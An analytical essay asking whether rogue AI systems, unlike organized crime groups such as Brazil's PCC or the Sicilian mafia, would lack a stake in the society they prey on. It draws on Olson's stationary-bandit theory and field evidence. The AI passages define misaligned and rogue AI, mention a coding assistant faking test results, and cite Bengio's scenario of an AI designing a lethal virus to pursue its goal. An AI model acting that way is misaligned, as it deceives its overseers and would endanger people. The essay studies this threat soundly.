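# Criminals' stake in the society they live off, and whether rogue AI would share it

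## The argument and its premises

Organized criminals make a lasting business of robbing people, cheating them or selling them illegal goods. They need the economy and the state they prey on, and would lose a great deal if either broke down. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that pursued goals nobody wanted it to have and slipped out of control might need neither. This is one argument against the hope that people could live with a few such systems the way they live with gangs. No large country has got rid of organized crime, but societies police it, suffer from it and carry on.

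### What one criminal group needs

In August 2025 Brazilian police and tax officials served about 350 search warrants over a fuel business. São Paulo prosecutors alleged that the First Capital Command (PCC), Brazil's largest criminal organization, took part in it. By the tax service's account, reported in Chagas (2025), *Feds Target Fuel Mafia In Major Anti-Crime Sweep*, the scheme needed nearly everything an honest fuel company needs, including customers, banking services, roads and harbours. Auditors found irregularities at more than 1,000 filling stations in ten states. Most of these took cash and card payments and passed criminal money through their bank accounts, and 52 billion reais (about $9.6 billion) went through the stations between 2020 and 2024. One payment company worked as a "parallel bank" and moved more than 46 billion reais, and some 40 investment funds held assets worth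 30 billion. Andrea Chaves of the tax service listed a port terminal and 1,600 trucks among the funds' holdings, according to Cyprus Mail's *Brazil carries out raids in crackdown on organised crime* (2025).

The raids hit the fuel producer Copape hard. A year earlier, the national petroleum agency had revoked its licence. Copape and its sister company Aster, a distributor, then asked the Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo (2024), the state's court of justice, for a court-supervised restructuring of their debts and an immediate order restoring the licence. An industry association told the court that the restructuring was a ploy to get the licence back. The judge refused the order because federal courts had already rejected the same request and a state judge has no power over a federal agency. She also observed that the group had had no revenue since at least July, when the agency published its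 decision. Her ruling does not mention the PCC, but it shows unusually clearly how much a business of this sort needs from the state, since one regulator's decision had stopped the income of a group that called itself one of the country's largest fuel distributors.

Much of the fuel case is still only alleged. Prosecutors charged 16 people in August 2026, and Grandi (2026), in *MP denuncia 16 alvos da Carbono Oculto por lavar dinheiro do PCC*, puts the sum involved at 2.9 billion reais, far below the totals officials announced in 2025. The tax service, Receita Federal, counted about 1 billion reais in frozen assets in its *Relatório Anual da Fiscalização 2025-2026*, but its own proceedings were unfinished.

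The business has adapted. The central bank banned a type of pooled account that the launderers had used, but prosecutors say the practice continued in other forms. Folha's *Genial simulava empréstimo para esquema ligado ao PCC, aponta Carbono Oculto* (2026) reports that investigators now allege the scheme also used a bank to pass off money from PCC-linked companies as ordinary loans. The bank says it has removed the director concerned. A year after the first raids, officials were still closing clandestine filling stations and cancelling company registrations, including 1,200 registrations in one operation, according to O Dia's *Ação contra PCC interdita postos clandestinos e cancela 1,2 mil CNPJs* (2026).

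In November 2026 Brazil's intelligence agency, Abin, presented a study of the country's criminal groups. The study found the PCC in property, energy supply, public transport, medical clinics and logging, according to *Estudo da Abin aponta infiltração do PCC em imóveis e serviços* (Wicker, 2026). Drugs remain the group's main income, and Abin's analysts link its spread into legal businesses to the need to hide drug money. *Brasil tem 31 organizações criminosas relevantes, aponta Abin* (NovoEste, 2026) reports that the study also found a significant PCC presence in 22 of Brazil's 27 federal units and members in 28 countries.

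### Terms

The *host society* is the economy, state and population from which an offender or an AI system draws what it needs. For the PCC's fuel trade, that means Brazil's drivers, payment companies, ports and licensing offices. A *stake* is what an actor would itself lose if the host society suffered serious damage. Dependence and stake are closely related but can differ. A seller who cuts one tank of petrol with methanol, as some in the Brazilian scheme allegedly did, depends entirely on drivers and roads, but that one tank does not shrink the economy enough for the seller to notice. The economist Mancur Olson called a stake an *encompassing interest* when it is large enough that harming the host's output noticeably lowers the taker's own income.

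A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and do not want. It is a *rogue AI* if it also acts outside the control of those responsible for it. A coding assistant that fakes its test results to earn a better score is misaligned, but its developers can still switch it off. A copy of it running on hijacked servers that they could not reach would be rogue.

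In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways "catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans". This definition depends on how much harm a system could do, not on whether anyone controls it. An AI that had escaped its owner and lived by petty fraud would be rogue by the control test, but Bengio's definition would exclude it unless it was also capable of catastrophe. His definition would include a very powerful system with dangerous goals that was still on its developer's machines. The choice matters here because the argument concludes that a population of rogue AIs would be especially dangerous, and defining rogue AI by its catastrophic potential grants much of that conclusion in advance.

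A disease is endemic when it is permanently present at some level, neither eliminated nor growing without limit. Organized crime in Brazil is endemic in this sense. A population of rogue AIs would be endemic if people kept finding and shutting down individual systems while others escaped or copied themselves, so that the number never reached zero. The term applies regardless of severity, to mild infections and deadly ones alike.

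Criminologists have begun to consider AI systems as possible offenders. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Campedelli (2025) asks whether theories of crime written for humans will be enough to explain what autonomous AI agents do to and with one another, and distinguishes three grades of bad conduct. Deviant behaviour breaks expectations without breaking rules, as when two agents collude to distort prices in an online market where no law forbids it. Unlawful behaviour breaks a codified rule, and criminal behaviour breaks the criminal law. Campedelli also borrows a distinction from earlier work between crimes *with* AI, *against* AI and *by* AI, and objects that most of the literature treats AI as a tool, with humans as the organizers and beneficiaries. This objection matters to the question of stakes because a crime committed with AI has a person behind it who collects the money and has to spend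 it somewhere, while a crime by a rogue AI may not.

### The argument

With those terms in place, the argument has four premises.

1. Criminals depend on the host society.
2. Their dependence gives them a reason to limit the damage they do to it.
3. That limit is part of why societies can live with crime that they never eliminate.
4. A misaligned AI may not depend on the host society, or may have goals that dependence does not check.

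Conclusion: an endemic population of rogue AIs would be riskier in kind than organized crime.

The claim is that rogue AIs might differ from criminal gangs in kind, not just in scale. A gang with twice the members does more damage, but it still has something to lose from general ruin. Rogue AIs might have nothing to lose from it, so even a small population with a modest record of harm could pose a danger that a gang of any size does not.

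According to the fourth premise, this restraint could fail in two ways. An AI might be *self-sufficient*, meaning it had the machinery to maintain and copy itself without people. Bengio asks readers to imagine systems like corporations that are smarter than any existing company and can act without human staff. Or an AI might still need people but harm them anyway in pursuit of its goal. Bengio's example is a system that people ask to fix climate change and that designs a virus to kill much of humanity, since humans are the main obstacle. Such a system might well depend on power stations with human crews when it released the virus, but that dependence would restrain it only if it cared about what happened afterwards.

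The premises are that criminals have one particular reason for restraint and that a rogue AI may lack it. These do not entail a difference in kind between the two unless we also assume that nothing else would restrain rogue AIs to a similar degree.

### Why societies leave some crime in place

The third premise has a competitor. Economists can explain why societies put up with crime without supposing that criminals hold back at all. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, treated law enforcement as something the public buys. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance that an offender is caught and convicted, and it decides the size and form of the punishment. Becker then added up everything that crime costs:

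*L* = *D*(*O*) + *C*(*p*, *O*) + *b* × *p* × *f* × *O*

Here *L* is the total loss to society and *O* the number of offences. *D* is the net harm that the offences do, and *C* is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, which rises with *p*, the probability of conviction. The last term is the cost of punishment, where *f* is the size of the punishment and *b* converts the offender's suffering into a cost to society. For a fine, *b* is near zero, because the money only changes hands. For prison it is above one, because society pays for the cells as well. Raising *p* or *f* reduces *O*. The public's problem is to choose the *p* and *f* that minimise *L*. There is no reason to expect *O* to be zero at that point, because extra policing is worthwhile only while it prevents more harm than it costs.

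For example, a hypothetical town would have 100 burglaries a year without police, each doing $10,000 of harm. If it spends *E* hundred thousand dollars on policing, it has 100 / (1 + *E*) burglaries, so each further dollar prevents fewer than the last. Leaving aside the cost of punishment, the combined cost of harm and policing is lowest when the town spends about $216,000, which leaves about 32 burglaries a year. Getting down to one burglary would take $9.9 million, and the extra spending would prevent only about $306,000 of harm.

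A society can leave crime in place because of cost alone, so its tolerance of crime is not evidence that its criminals are holding back. Restraint can still matter because it can reduce the harm each offence does. If every burglary in the example were a hundred times as harmful, the level worth tolerating would fall from 32 to about 3. If a stake in the host society keeps criminals from the most destructive acts open to them, it keeps *D* low and increases the amount of crime that the society can sensibly tolerate. The third premise requires this contribution, and is therefore worded to make the limit only "part of" the explanation. In Becker's model, the right amount of enforcement also depends on the cost of catching and convicting offenders and on how they respond to enforcement, and both could be different for software that can copy itself.

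### Three claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that gangs don't burn down the cities they live off may be making any of three claims. The first is that criminals do less damage than they could. The second is that they hold back because of their stake in the host society. The third is that their restraint is what makes crime bearable.

The PCC's fuel trade shows how little the first of these premises supports the others. Even if the group could do far more damage to Brazil than it does, fear of the police might explain its restraint just as well as any interest in Brazil's prosperity, since a gang that sabotaged ports would face much heavier enforcement. In Becker's model, offenders respond to the chance and size of punishment, and no further motive is needed. Members might also hold back because their families live in Brazil. In either case the restraint would be real, but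 the group's stake in Brazil's prosperity would not be its cause. If fear of punishment is the cause, a rogue AI's restraint would depend on whether anyone could punish it, not on whether it needed the economy.

The last claim can fail even where the other two hold. Gangs might spare the host society out of self-interest, while crime stayed bearable mainly because gangs are weaker than the state, which has more money, weapons and people. The important question about rogue AIs would then be how capable they were compared with the people and systems policing them. Gangs that show restraint can also still do a great deal of damage. The Brazilian tax service has already assessed more than 8.67 billion reais in unpaid federal taxes against participants in the fuel scheme, and Robert Muggah of the Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, told reporters that the PCC and its allies were "undermining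 trust in the financial system and governance".

### Which premises are matters of fact

How much criminals depend on the society they live off is mostly an empirical question. A thief needs someone to steal from, almost by definition, but some groups would lose more than others if their surroundings collapsed. A fuel cartel with a port terminal would probably lose more than a band of raiders who can move to the next province.

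Criminals who depend on a society have a reason for restraint if they want income over many years, take a large enough share of what the society produces, and put enough weight on the future. Under those conditions, it follows by arithmetic that taking everything now is a mistake. Whether real offenders meet the conditions, and whether they act on the reason they have, are empirical questions.

The claim that criminals' restraint helps make crime bearable is causal, and probably the hardest of the four to test. Testing it would mean comparing our world with one in which criminals had no stake and everything else was the same, which nobody can observe. The claim also involves a value judgement, since people disagree about what is bearable, as a shopkeeper paying protection money and a finance ministry might.

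The fourth premise is that an AI *may* lack dependence on people or have goals that such dependence would not check. If this means only that such an AI is conceptually possible, it is easy to defend, because nothing in the idea of an AI system requires it to need people for ever or to want things that only a living society can supply. But the conclusion holds only if the chance is large enough to worry about, which depends on facts about power supplies, chip factories and how developers train these systems. Some of these facts are changing from year to year.

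## Why someone who lives by taking leaves something behind

The clearest argument that thieves have a reason to hold back is part of a theory about kings in Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson wanted to explain why most large societies in history have had governments instead of anarchy. He did not believe that their people had ever agreed to set one up, because someone who works for public order in a society of a million bears the whole burden of that work and gets about a millionth of the benefit. So he looked for a person who would gain enough from order to provide it out of self-interest, and he found one while reading about a Chinese warlord.

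In the 1920s men with private armies ruled much of China. They taxed the people under them heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for fighting bandits, and he defeated the fairly large force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Olson found this puzzling at first, because Feng was robbing them too and, unlike the bandits, didn't leave afterwards.

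### From roving to stationary bandits

A *roving bandit* takes everything he can carry, since whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this have little reason to grow or build anything a thief could take. Before long there is little to steal, and the bandits are poor too.

Now suppose one bandit is strong enough to hold a territory and keep other thieves out. He can take a regular share instead of the lot. His victims know that they will keep the rest, so they work and save, and he ends up with more than plunder would have brought him. Because they pay him every year, he loses money whenever somebody kills or maims one of them, which gives him a reason to prevent it. He will even pay for public goods if they add enough to the income he taxes. This is Olson's *stationary bandit*, and he thought that governments of large populations normally began with one. (He was writing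 about states, though at least one writer has since applied the theory to superintelligent AI.)

A bandit can leave something behind without being kind. Olson compared him to a rancher who makes sure his cattle have water and protection, and argued that the phrase "predatory state" is misleading because it suggests a wolf among elk. But he was just as clear that the rancher takes as much as he can. The same self-interest that makes a bandit settle down also makes him raise his demands until any further increase would lower his income.

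### How much the taker leaves

Suppose a village produces a harvest of 100(1 − *t*) when takers demand a share *t* of it. If nobody takes anything, the harvest is 100, and if the villagers expect to lose everything, they grow nothing. A single taker receives his share of the harvest, which is 100*t*(1 − *t*). He gets 16 whether he takes 20% of a harvest of 80 or 80% of a harvest of 20. He does best by taking 50%, which gives him 25 of a harvest of 50 and leaves the villagers the other 25.

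The taker stops at 50% because he bears half of any further loss. If he took one more unit from the village at that point, output would fall by two units, and his half of the loss would cancel his gain. Olson's general rule is that a taker with an encompassing interest stops when the last dollar he takes costs society the reciprocal of his share. Someone who gets half of all income stops when that dollar costs society two dollars, and someone who gets a fifth stops when it costs five.

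Now suppose four takers work the same village, each ignoring the losses he causes the others. If three of them take 60% in total, the fourth gets 100*x*(0.4 − *x*) by taking a share *x*, and he does best at 20%. All four are in the same position, so each takes 20%. Together they take 80%, output falls to 20, and they share 16, or 4 apiece. The villagers keep 4. The four together get less than a single taker would, and the villagers lose most of what they had. Olson's claim that people may prefer one thief to several therefore holds even if the one thief is just as greedy.

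Three years later, McGuire and Olson (1996) formalized the argument in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. They argued that the settled bandit has a "monopoly over crime", which limits how much he takes and makes him pay for public goods. They also proved that a ruling majority whose members earn market income takes less than an autocrat would, and that it takes nothing for itself if its share of that income is large enough.

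Suppose the single taker in the village also owns a quarter of the fields, and so receives a quarter of whatever is left after his levy. He now does best by taking a third of the harvest instead of half. If he owns half the fields, he does best by taking nothing. Criminals who buy honest businesses therefore have a reason to steal less, but the effect is small unless they own a sizeable part of the economy they steal from.

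### Why a taker in a hurry takes everything

The argument so far assumes that the taker sets a rate he will apply year after year. Olson pointed out that a ruler who only wants to get through the next year has different incentives. He gains by seizing any asset worth more now than the tax it would yield over that year, by defaulting on his debts, and by printing money to spend before prices rise. A ruler with no reason to care about future output behaves exactly like a roving bandit.

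How patient does a taker have to be? Let *T* be what he gets each year from a regular share. If he takes everything instead, he gets a larger sum *S* once and then a small amount *s* in every later year, because the villagers no longer plant much. Let *d* be his discount factor, so that next year's income is worth *d* times this year's, income in the year after that *d*² times, and so on. A regular share for ever is then worth *T* / (1 − *d*), while taking everything is worth *S* + *d* × *s* / (1 − *d*). Restraint pays if

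*T* / (1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *d* × *s* / (1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

In the village, *T* is 25. The villagers planted expecting to lose half, so the harvest available to seize is 50, and *S* is 50. If the ruined village yields 5 a year afterwards, the threshold is 25 / 45, or about 0.56. A taker who values next year's dollar at 56 cents or more does better to leave half the harvest.

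The discount factor *d* also has to reflect the chance that the taker won't be there to collect. Suppose he values next year's money at 95% of this year's and has an even chance of still holding the village. His discount factor is 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.48, so he does better by taking everything now. He would need roughly a 58% chance of keeping the village each year for restraint to be the better choice. A gang leader who expects to be dead or in prison soon can therefore take everything without being reckless.

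Olson used the same reasoning to explain why subjects so often cheered for dynasties. A king who expects to reign for a long time, and who cares what his son will inherit, has a reason to protect property. In wartime, a ruler who may lose a province next year has reason to strip it this year, even if he expects to go on ruling somewhere. Even a patient absolute ruler can't be held to his promises, so his subjects invest less from the start, knowing he might turn to plunder later. In the village, a taker whom nobody trusted would get less than 25 a year however well he behaved.

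### Organized crime as a settled business

The economist Thomas Schelling had made a related argument about gangsters a quarter of a century earlier, in an appendix to the *Task Force Report* on organized crime (1967) by the President's Commission on Law Enforcement and Administration of Justice. A criminal monopolist who opens restaurants frightens rival owners out of business, whereas an extortionist takes part of their profits. Schelling wrote that extortion of this sort "like a parasite, wants a healthy host", because the extortionist's cut grows with the owners' income.

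Schelling's main example was a Miami gambling syndicate that a Senate committee had investigated. It nominally sold a wire service to illegal bookmakers, but its real business was demanding half their earnings, mostly by using the local police to threaten them. Schelling compared it to a tax authority. The 50% rate is also the best one for the single taker in the village, but that is a coincidence, since a different response to the levy would have made a different rate the best. More tellingly, the syndicate apparently made no attempt to limit the number of bookmakers so long as they paid, since an organization that taxes a trade has no reason to shrink it.

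Schelling also gave a reason why a large criminal organization might be less violent than many small ones. The whaling industry loses if it kills off the whales, but no single whaler takes much account of that when he decides how many to catch. In the same way, a lone hijacker may kill a truck driver to remove a witness, and other criminals then suffer from the public anger and extra policing. A dominant organization would suffer most of that harm itself, so it has a reason to discipline the hijacker. *The Industrial Organization of the Mafia*, a more recent study, uses declassified FBI reports to make a similar case about the American Mafia. When members started violent disputes, the police investigations that followed also hurt other members, and the organization dealt with this through hierarchy and an elaborate system of internal courts.

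The criminals here are mostly trying to avoid police attention, so only the extortionist who wants his victims to prosper holds back because he has a stake in them.

In *Defense of Organized Crime*, the economist Buchanan (1972) argued that the public can gain when a monopoly controls a criminal trade. Economists usually object that a monopolist sells less than competing firms would in order to charge more. Selling less hurts the public when the product is useful but benefits it when the product is harmful. Buchanan added that police can watch and control a few large groups more cheaply than many small ones.

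A drug seller with a monopoly, though, sells less because scarcity raises his price, and he would do so even if he were indifferent to his customers' health and the country's economy. The lone taker in the village has no such motive and leaves more behind because he would suffer from the damage. A criminal monopoly can therefore reduce harm for either reason, so evidence that a cartel keeps supply down doesn't show whether it has a stake in the society it sells to.

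Later economists found complications. *Police Corruption and Criminal Monopoly* (Sisk 1982) examined the proposal that the public should encourage monopoly in victimless crimes, taking into account that police often supply these criminals with services. Marceau and Mongrain (2022) built a model in which the number of gangs depends on enforcement. For a fixed set of gangs, more deterrence reduces crime. But under some conditions it also increases the number of competing gangs, and total illegal output rises. That gives some support to Buchanan, since in these cases the crackdown does harm by breaking up the market.

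Garoupa (1997) was less confident that a criminal monopolist would avoid destruction. *The Economics of Organized Crime and Optimal Law Enforcement* models a boss who charges small criminals for permission to operate and wrecks the businesses of some who refuse. If he knows what each of them earns, he can charge each the most they will pay, so they all pay and he wrecks nothing. If he has to charge everyone the same fee, those with the least to lose refuse, and he destroys some businesses. Tougher policing can then make matters worse, because it cuts what small criminals earn and more of them stop paying. The lone taker in the village avoids this problem only because everyone there pays a percentage that he can apparently observe and collect without trouble.

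In *Crime and Economics*, which consists of excerpts from a lecture, Schelling called this "not a decisive argument" and said it would not apply to every criminal trade. Some trades can't support a monopoly. Nobody could corner the sale of cigarettes to minors, for instance, because every 21-year-old is a possible supplier. He also thought monopolies in forbidden goods depend on the law, which keeps honest competitors out.

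### Small shares, rivals and places to go

A more basic difficulty is that a criminal group's share of the economy is small. Olson remarked that a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity. By his rule, it has no reason to stop pressing for favours until they cost society at least a hundred times what it gains. Gangs usually have an even smaller share. The filling stations in the PCC fuel case handled roughly 10 billion reais a year, in an economy that produces about 10 trillion. Even if all of that had been profit, which it wasn't, the group's share would have been 0.1%, and it would have borne only one real of every thousand in damage it did to the national economy. The PCC has other income, mainly from drugs, but it would need far more to bear a substantial part of the damage.

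The theory is more plausible on a smaller scale. A gang that collects a tenth of what the shops on a few streets earn has a noticeable interest in whether they stay open, but no comparable interest in shops elsewhere in the city. If criminals have encompassing interests, these will usually cover only a district or a trade, and criminals should show no such restraint outside it.

Even a tiny share gives its owner something to lose from total ruin. If one of the four takers burned down the whole village, he would lose his 4 a year for ever, and his loss would be no smaller because the other three lost as much. A gang with a 0.1 per cent share of an economy might therefore care little about ordinary damage and still have good reason not to destroy the economy altogether.

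Rivals weaken this reason too. Suppose one of the four takers can seize the entire harvest of 20 before the others arrive. The ruined village then yields 5 a year, which all four share. He would give up 4 a year in exchange for 20 once and 1.25 a year afterwards. His threshold is 16 / 18.75, or about 0.85, compared with 0.56 for the lone taker. Waiting looks even worse if he suspects that another taker is planning the same thing. Wilke's *The Investment Theory of Wars* makes a similar point about rulers, showing that McGuire and Olson's results hold only under certain circumstances once autocrats can go to war with one another.

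The formula also assumes that a taker who ruins the village has nowhere better to go. If he could collect 20 a year in a neighbouring valley, *s* would be 20, and the threshold would rise from 0.56 to 0.83. At 25 a year, the threshold would reach 1, and no amount of patience would make him spare the village. Most gangs have no such alternative to a whole country, because drug dealers need customers and extortionists need shopkeepers anywhere they go. But a gang that ruins one street may well be able to move to another.

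### Rulers who wanted something other than revenue

All of this assumes that the taker wants income. The economist Tyler Cowen questioned that assumption in *Are stationary bandits better?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He wrote that Stalin and Mao, both stationary bandits, may have been maximizing personal power "or perhaps something even more idiosyncratic". He also suggested that a settled ruler might resist reform harder than a passing one, for fear that a richer and freer population would overthrow him.

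Olson's article contains the best reply to the point about power. He wrote that the costs of autocracy come mostly from rulers' appetites for military power, prestige and territory, and that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large part of the country's output. He added in a note that Stalin had found a way to extract a larger share of output than any other kind of regime had, and that this explained how the Soviet Union became a superpower. On this view, a ruler who wants power needs an economy that can produce tanks and steel, so he will protect output for much the same reason as a greedy ruler.

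This reasoning works as long as a ruler needs output to get what he wants. It works badly for the parts of Stalin's and Mao's rule that probably worried Cowen most. Both men pursued policies that led to famines, which killed millions of the peasants who grew the grain. Perhaps some of those policies were mistakes by rulers who wanted more output and were wrong about how to get it. But a ruler who would accept a smaller harvest in return for firmer control over the peasants is not making a mistake by his own standards, and the village arithmetic doesn't apply to him. Olson conceded that rational self-interest was a "caricature" of human motives, though he thought his results would probably hold under more realistic assumptions.

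Cowen's worry about reform is harder to answer, because it holds even for a ruler who cares only about income. The patience condition used the same discount factor for both choices. Suppose instead that prosperous villagers are likely to throw the taker out and ruined ones are not, so that his discount factor is 0.6 if he shows restraint and 0.9 if he plunders. Restraint is worth 25 / 0.4, or 62.5, and plunder 50 + 0.9 × 5 / 0.1, or 95. He does better by plundering, although he would have chosen restraint if both factors had been 0.6, or both 0.9. Criminal groups could easily face a choice like this, since a richer town can afford more police.

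## Whether real criminal groups hold back because of their stake

The taker in Olson's story knows how big the harvest is and how long he is likely to stay. To test whether armed men behave like him, economists need a region with many takers, hardly any police, and a year-by-year record of what happened in each village. Eastern Congo has had many takers since the 1990s, when the central government lost control of large areas there, and a group of researchers has been compiling village records since 2012.

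### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, used two rises in the price of minerals that people in the region dig by hand. In 2000 Sony announced a new games console for Christmas that needed coltan, an ore used in electronics. Processing firms rushed to buy it, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram before collapsing at the end of the year. Gold rose more slowly, mostly after 2006, as investors looked for a safe investment, and by 2012 it cost up to six times as much as before.

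Coltan is much easier to tax than gold. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of it a day, and porters carry it out in sacks that nobody could hide. A day's gold weighs ten grams at most, and miners sometimes swallow it to hide it.

Ten surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, which had 411 mines in total. They worked with local elders and held private interviews to work out who had controlled each place in every year since 1995, what those people had taxed, and who had attacked. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared places that had coltan or gold with places that had neither as the world prices of the two minerals changed.

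When the price of coltan rose, armed groups took over coltan mines, taxed shipments of the ore and protected the miners. They did this mainly at mines near an airstrip, where traders could fly the ore out. When the price of gold rose, they couldn't tax the gold itself, so they sold work permits and settled in the villages where the miners' families spent the money. There they charged poll taxes and market taxes, and set up tax offices and courts to settle disputes. An index of how far armed groups had settled in rose by 0.16 standard deviations at the mines for each doubling of the coltan price, and by 0.33 in the villages for each doubling of the gold price. These effects are modest, but they appear where Olson's theory would predict.

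Settling in was often violent. In the year of the coltan rush, the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 in gold areas, apparently because groups fought over the mines before anyone could tax them.

Settled rule did not always leave people better off, either. Sánchez de la Sierra built an index of household welfare from cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher under local and regional militias, and 0.32 higher under units of the Congolese army, which ran illegal rackets. Armed groups representing foreign interests also taxed and guarded the mines, but households under their rule had no measurable gain, and these groups carried out 60% of the 931 attacks on villages in the data. He attributes the difference to how much each kind of group cares about the population. All of them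 made money from the villages they held, so a financial stake can't explain it.

A price rise is also an imperfect test of Olson's argument about time. A higher coltan price makes a mine more valuable to hold, but it attracts rivals who may drive out the group holding it, so that group might expect to stay for a longer or shorter time.

### What the rebels did when the taxes stopped

A cleaner test came in 2009, when an army took away a rebel group's tax base almost overnight. *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka, Sánchez de la Sierra and colleagues, 2025) studies what the rebels did next.

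The rebels were the FDLR, a Hutu-led group of Rwandan origin, and since 2005 they had ruled most of Basile, a district of remote forest villages that no car could reach. They collected a poll tax in 94% of their villages and road tolls in 83%. The average household paid them about $65 a year. They also ran courts. In a given year, their villages were about half as likely as villages elsewhere to be attacked by any armed group.

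In March 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations launched an operation called Kimia II, with about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 rebels. The Congolese government had agreed to it as a concession to Rwanda over a conflict in another province, so events in these villages are unlikely to have prompted it. The FDLR left Basile without a fight. Its fighters moved into the nearby hills and forest, where they could still reach their old villages, and the army had too few soldiers in the area to stop them.

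Henn and colleagues estimate that the chance of the FDLR attacking one of these villages in a given year had been 7% and rose by 24 percentage points. Villagers described nearly all the additional attacks as pillage. The chance of a punitive attack rose by about 4 points, and attempts to retake territory did not rise. Kidnappings, usually of men to carry the loot, had happened in 6% of villages a year, and that share rose by 23 points. Rapes had happened in 4% of villages a year, and that share rose by 12 points. The raids went on for four or five years, until the army secured the district and the rebels moved away.

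The rebels had held back earlier because taxing a village paid more than looting it. An average raid brought in goods worth $5,465, while taxing the same village brought in $17,902 a year, as much as a raid every 3.7 months. This made the patience condition easy to meet. Even a commander who cared only about the current year would have done better to tax a village than to loot it if he expected to be there for more than about four months, but after 2009 he could no longer expect that.

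Henn and colleagues considered two other explanations. The rebels might have been taking revenge, but they raided richer households, which they identified through informants, and officials, militiamen and relatives of the chief were at no clearly greater risk. Twenty-two former FDLR members described 51 attacks and said theft was the motive for 42 of them. The rebels might also have become poorer and readier to rob anyone, but then raids should have increased everywhere, and they increased only in villages where the FDLR no longer collected regularly. Even before 2009, the same factions had pillaged villages outside their control, so how they treated a village depended on whether they expected to collect there again.

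The villagers had paid a good deal for this restraint. Before the operation, an average household lost about $68 a year to taxes and theft, and afterward it lost about $24 less. The extra money had paid for safety, largely from the rebels themselves.

The original survey covered only 18 villages in Basile, and people were recalling events from years earlier. But the result also appears in a separate public database of conflict events, and when the researchers returned in 2022 and added more villages, they found much the same pattern. They also compared Kimia II with an earlier peace agreement that had brought other rebel groups into the national army. In the villages those groups gave up, violence fell from 30% to under 10%. But new armed groups multiplied in the following years, some of them openly demanding army posts, and the researchers think people had learned from the agreement that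 rebellion is rewarded.

The evidence from eastern Congo therefore supports the idea that a stake restrains armed men. But there, one group ruled a village almost completely and took a substantial share of its income, perhaps 7 to 11%. Few gangs in richer countries have a comparable stake.

### What the Sicilian mafia takes and leaves

Cosa Nostra, the Sicilian mafia, operates inside a functioning state and collects a regular payment, the *pizzo*, from legal businesses. *Resisting the Extortion Racket* cites a 2010 estimate that more than 80% of firms and shops in cities like Palermo paid the *pizzo*.

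Balletta and Lavezzi (2023), in *The economics of extortion*, matched extortion payments recorded in court documents with company accounts for 120 firms. Excluding one construction company that paid about €14,000 a month, the average payment was €577 a month. They estimate that a firm ten times the size of another pays only about a quarter more, or about twice as much in construction and transport. The mafia therefore takes about 40% of the operating profits of small firms and about 2% of those of large ones.

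Balletta and Lavezzi explain the 2% without assuming that the mafia holds back to protect the companies that matter most to the island. In their model, the mafia wants as much money as possible, but it can see only a firm's size and has to guess its profits. If it took most of the profits of big firms, productive owners would stay small to look poor. So it leaves big firms much of their profit and charges small ones enough to make staying small unattractive. The fees that earn the mafia the most are so high for the weakest businesses that some never open. If the mafia could see every firm's profits, it would take all of them without discouraging anyone from investing.

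The mafia has a kind of stake in each firm, since it earns more from a firm that has grown, but nothing in the model gives it a reason to care about Sicily's economy as a whole. Schelling's simpler explanation for the lighter burden on big companies is that it is hard to find the right person to threaten in a building full of offices.

The sample leaves out businesses that the pizzo closed or kept from opening, because court files record only those that were open and paying. In northern Italy, where mafias arrived later, Piemontese (*Uncovering Illegal and Underground Economies*, 2020) estimated that they take between 0.5 and 5% of the output of the firms that pay. She had no records of payments, so she inferred these figures from indirect evidence.

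### How much harm a settled mafia does

*The Economic Costs of Organised Crime* (Pinotti, 2015) gives the best-known estimate of what mafias cost a region's economy. Sicily, Campania and Calabria have had mafias for as long as Italy has existed, so nobody knows what they would look like without them. Apulia and Basilicata, in the south-east, had little organized crime until the 1970s, when members of the Sicilian and Campanian mafias moved in, some to escape a war among mafia families and others to open up new markets. Pinotti's estimate depends on the assumption that their arrival was largely unrelated to how the two regions' economies were doing.

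He combined the Italian regions with little mafia activity into a weighted average, choosing the weights so that it resembled Apulia and Basilicata in the years before the mafias came. This "synthetic control" estimates what the two regions would have been like without the mafias. The two regions had kept pace with the rest of the mafia-free south until the mid-1970s. Over the following thirty years, their output per person fell 16% behind the control. Their murder rate, which had matched the control's, rose above it by three killings a year per 100,000 people, twice the average murder rate in post-war Italy. Becker and Klößner (2017) repeated the calculation with different software and concluded that the 16% is slightly too high.

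Electricity use, which reflects both legal and illegal activity, fell behind by even more. This suggests that business had not simply gone underground. Private investment shrank as the violence grew, and less productive public investment partly replaced it.

This is a lot of damage for groups that supposedly want a healthy local economy. Their stake may be too small to hold them back. A mafia that took 5% of a region's income would bear less than one point of a sixteen-point loss. The source of their income may matter too. Pinotti quotes the anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone as saying that more than a fifth of mafia profits come from public investment. Taxpayers elsewhere partly fund public works in a poor region, so a mafia that lives off those contracts can do well while local private business declines.

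Apulia and Basilicata kept growing for three decades, though more slowly, so the damage fell short of ruin. Even if the mafias' stake kept them from doing something worse, it did not prevent the 16% loss.

### Cosa Nostra's war on the state

Cosa Nostra did do something worse for a short time. Falcone had built the case for a mass trial that convicted hundreds of its members in 1987, and Italy's highest court confirmed most of the convictions in January 1992. That year the organization killed Falcone and then his colleague Paolo Borsellino. In 1993 it set off bombs in Rome, Milan and Florence.

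Cosa Nostra meant these attacks to frighten the government into giving way. Instead, the government put thousands of soldiers on the streets of Sicily, imposed harsher prison conditions and made a long run of arrests, including that of Cosa Nostra's leader, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993. His eventual successor, Bernardo Provenzano, avoided capture until 2006. Under him Cosa Nostra gave up attacks on the state, killed much less often and kept collecting the pizzo.

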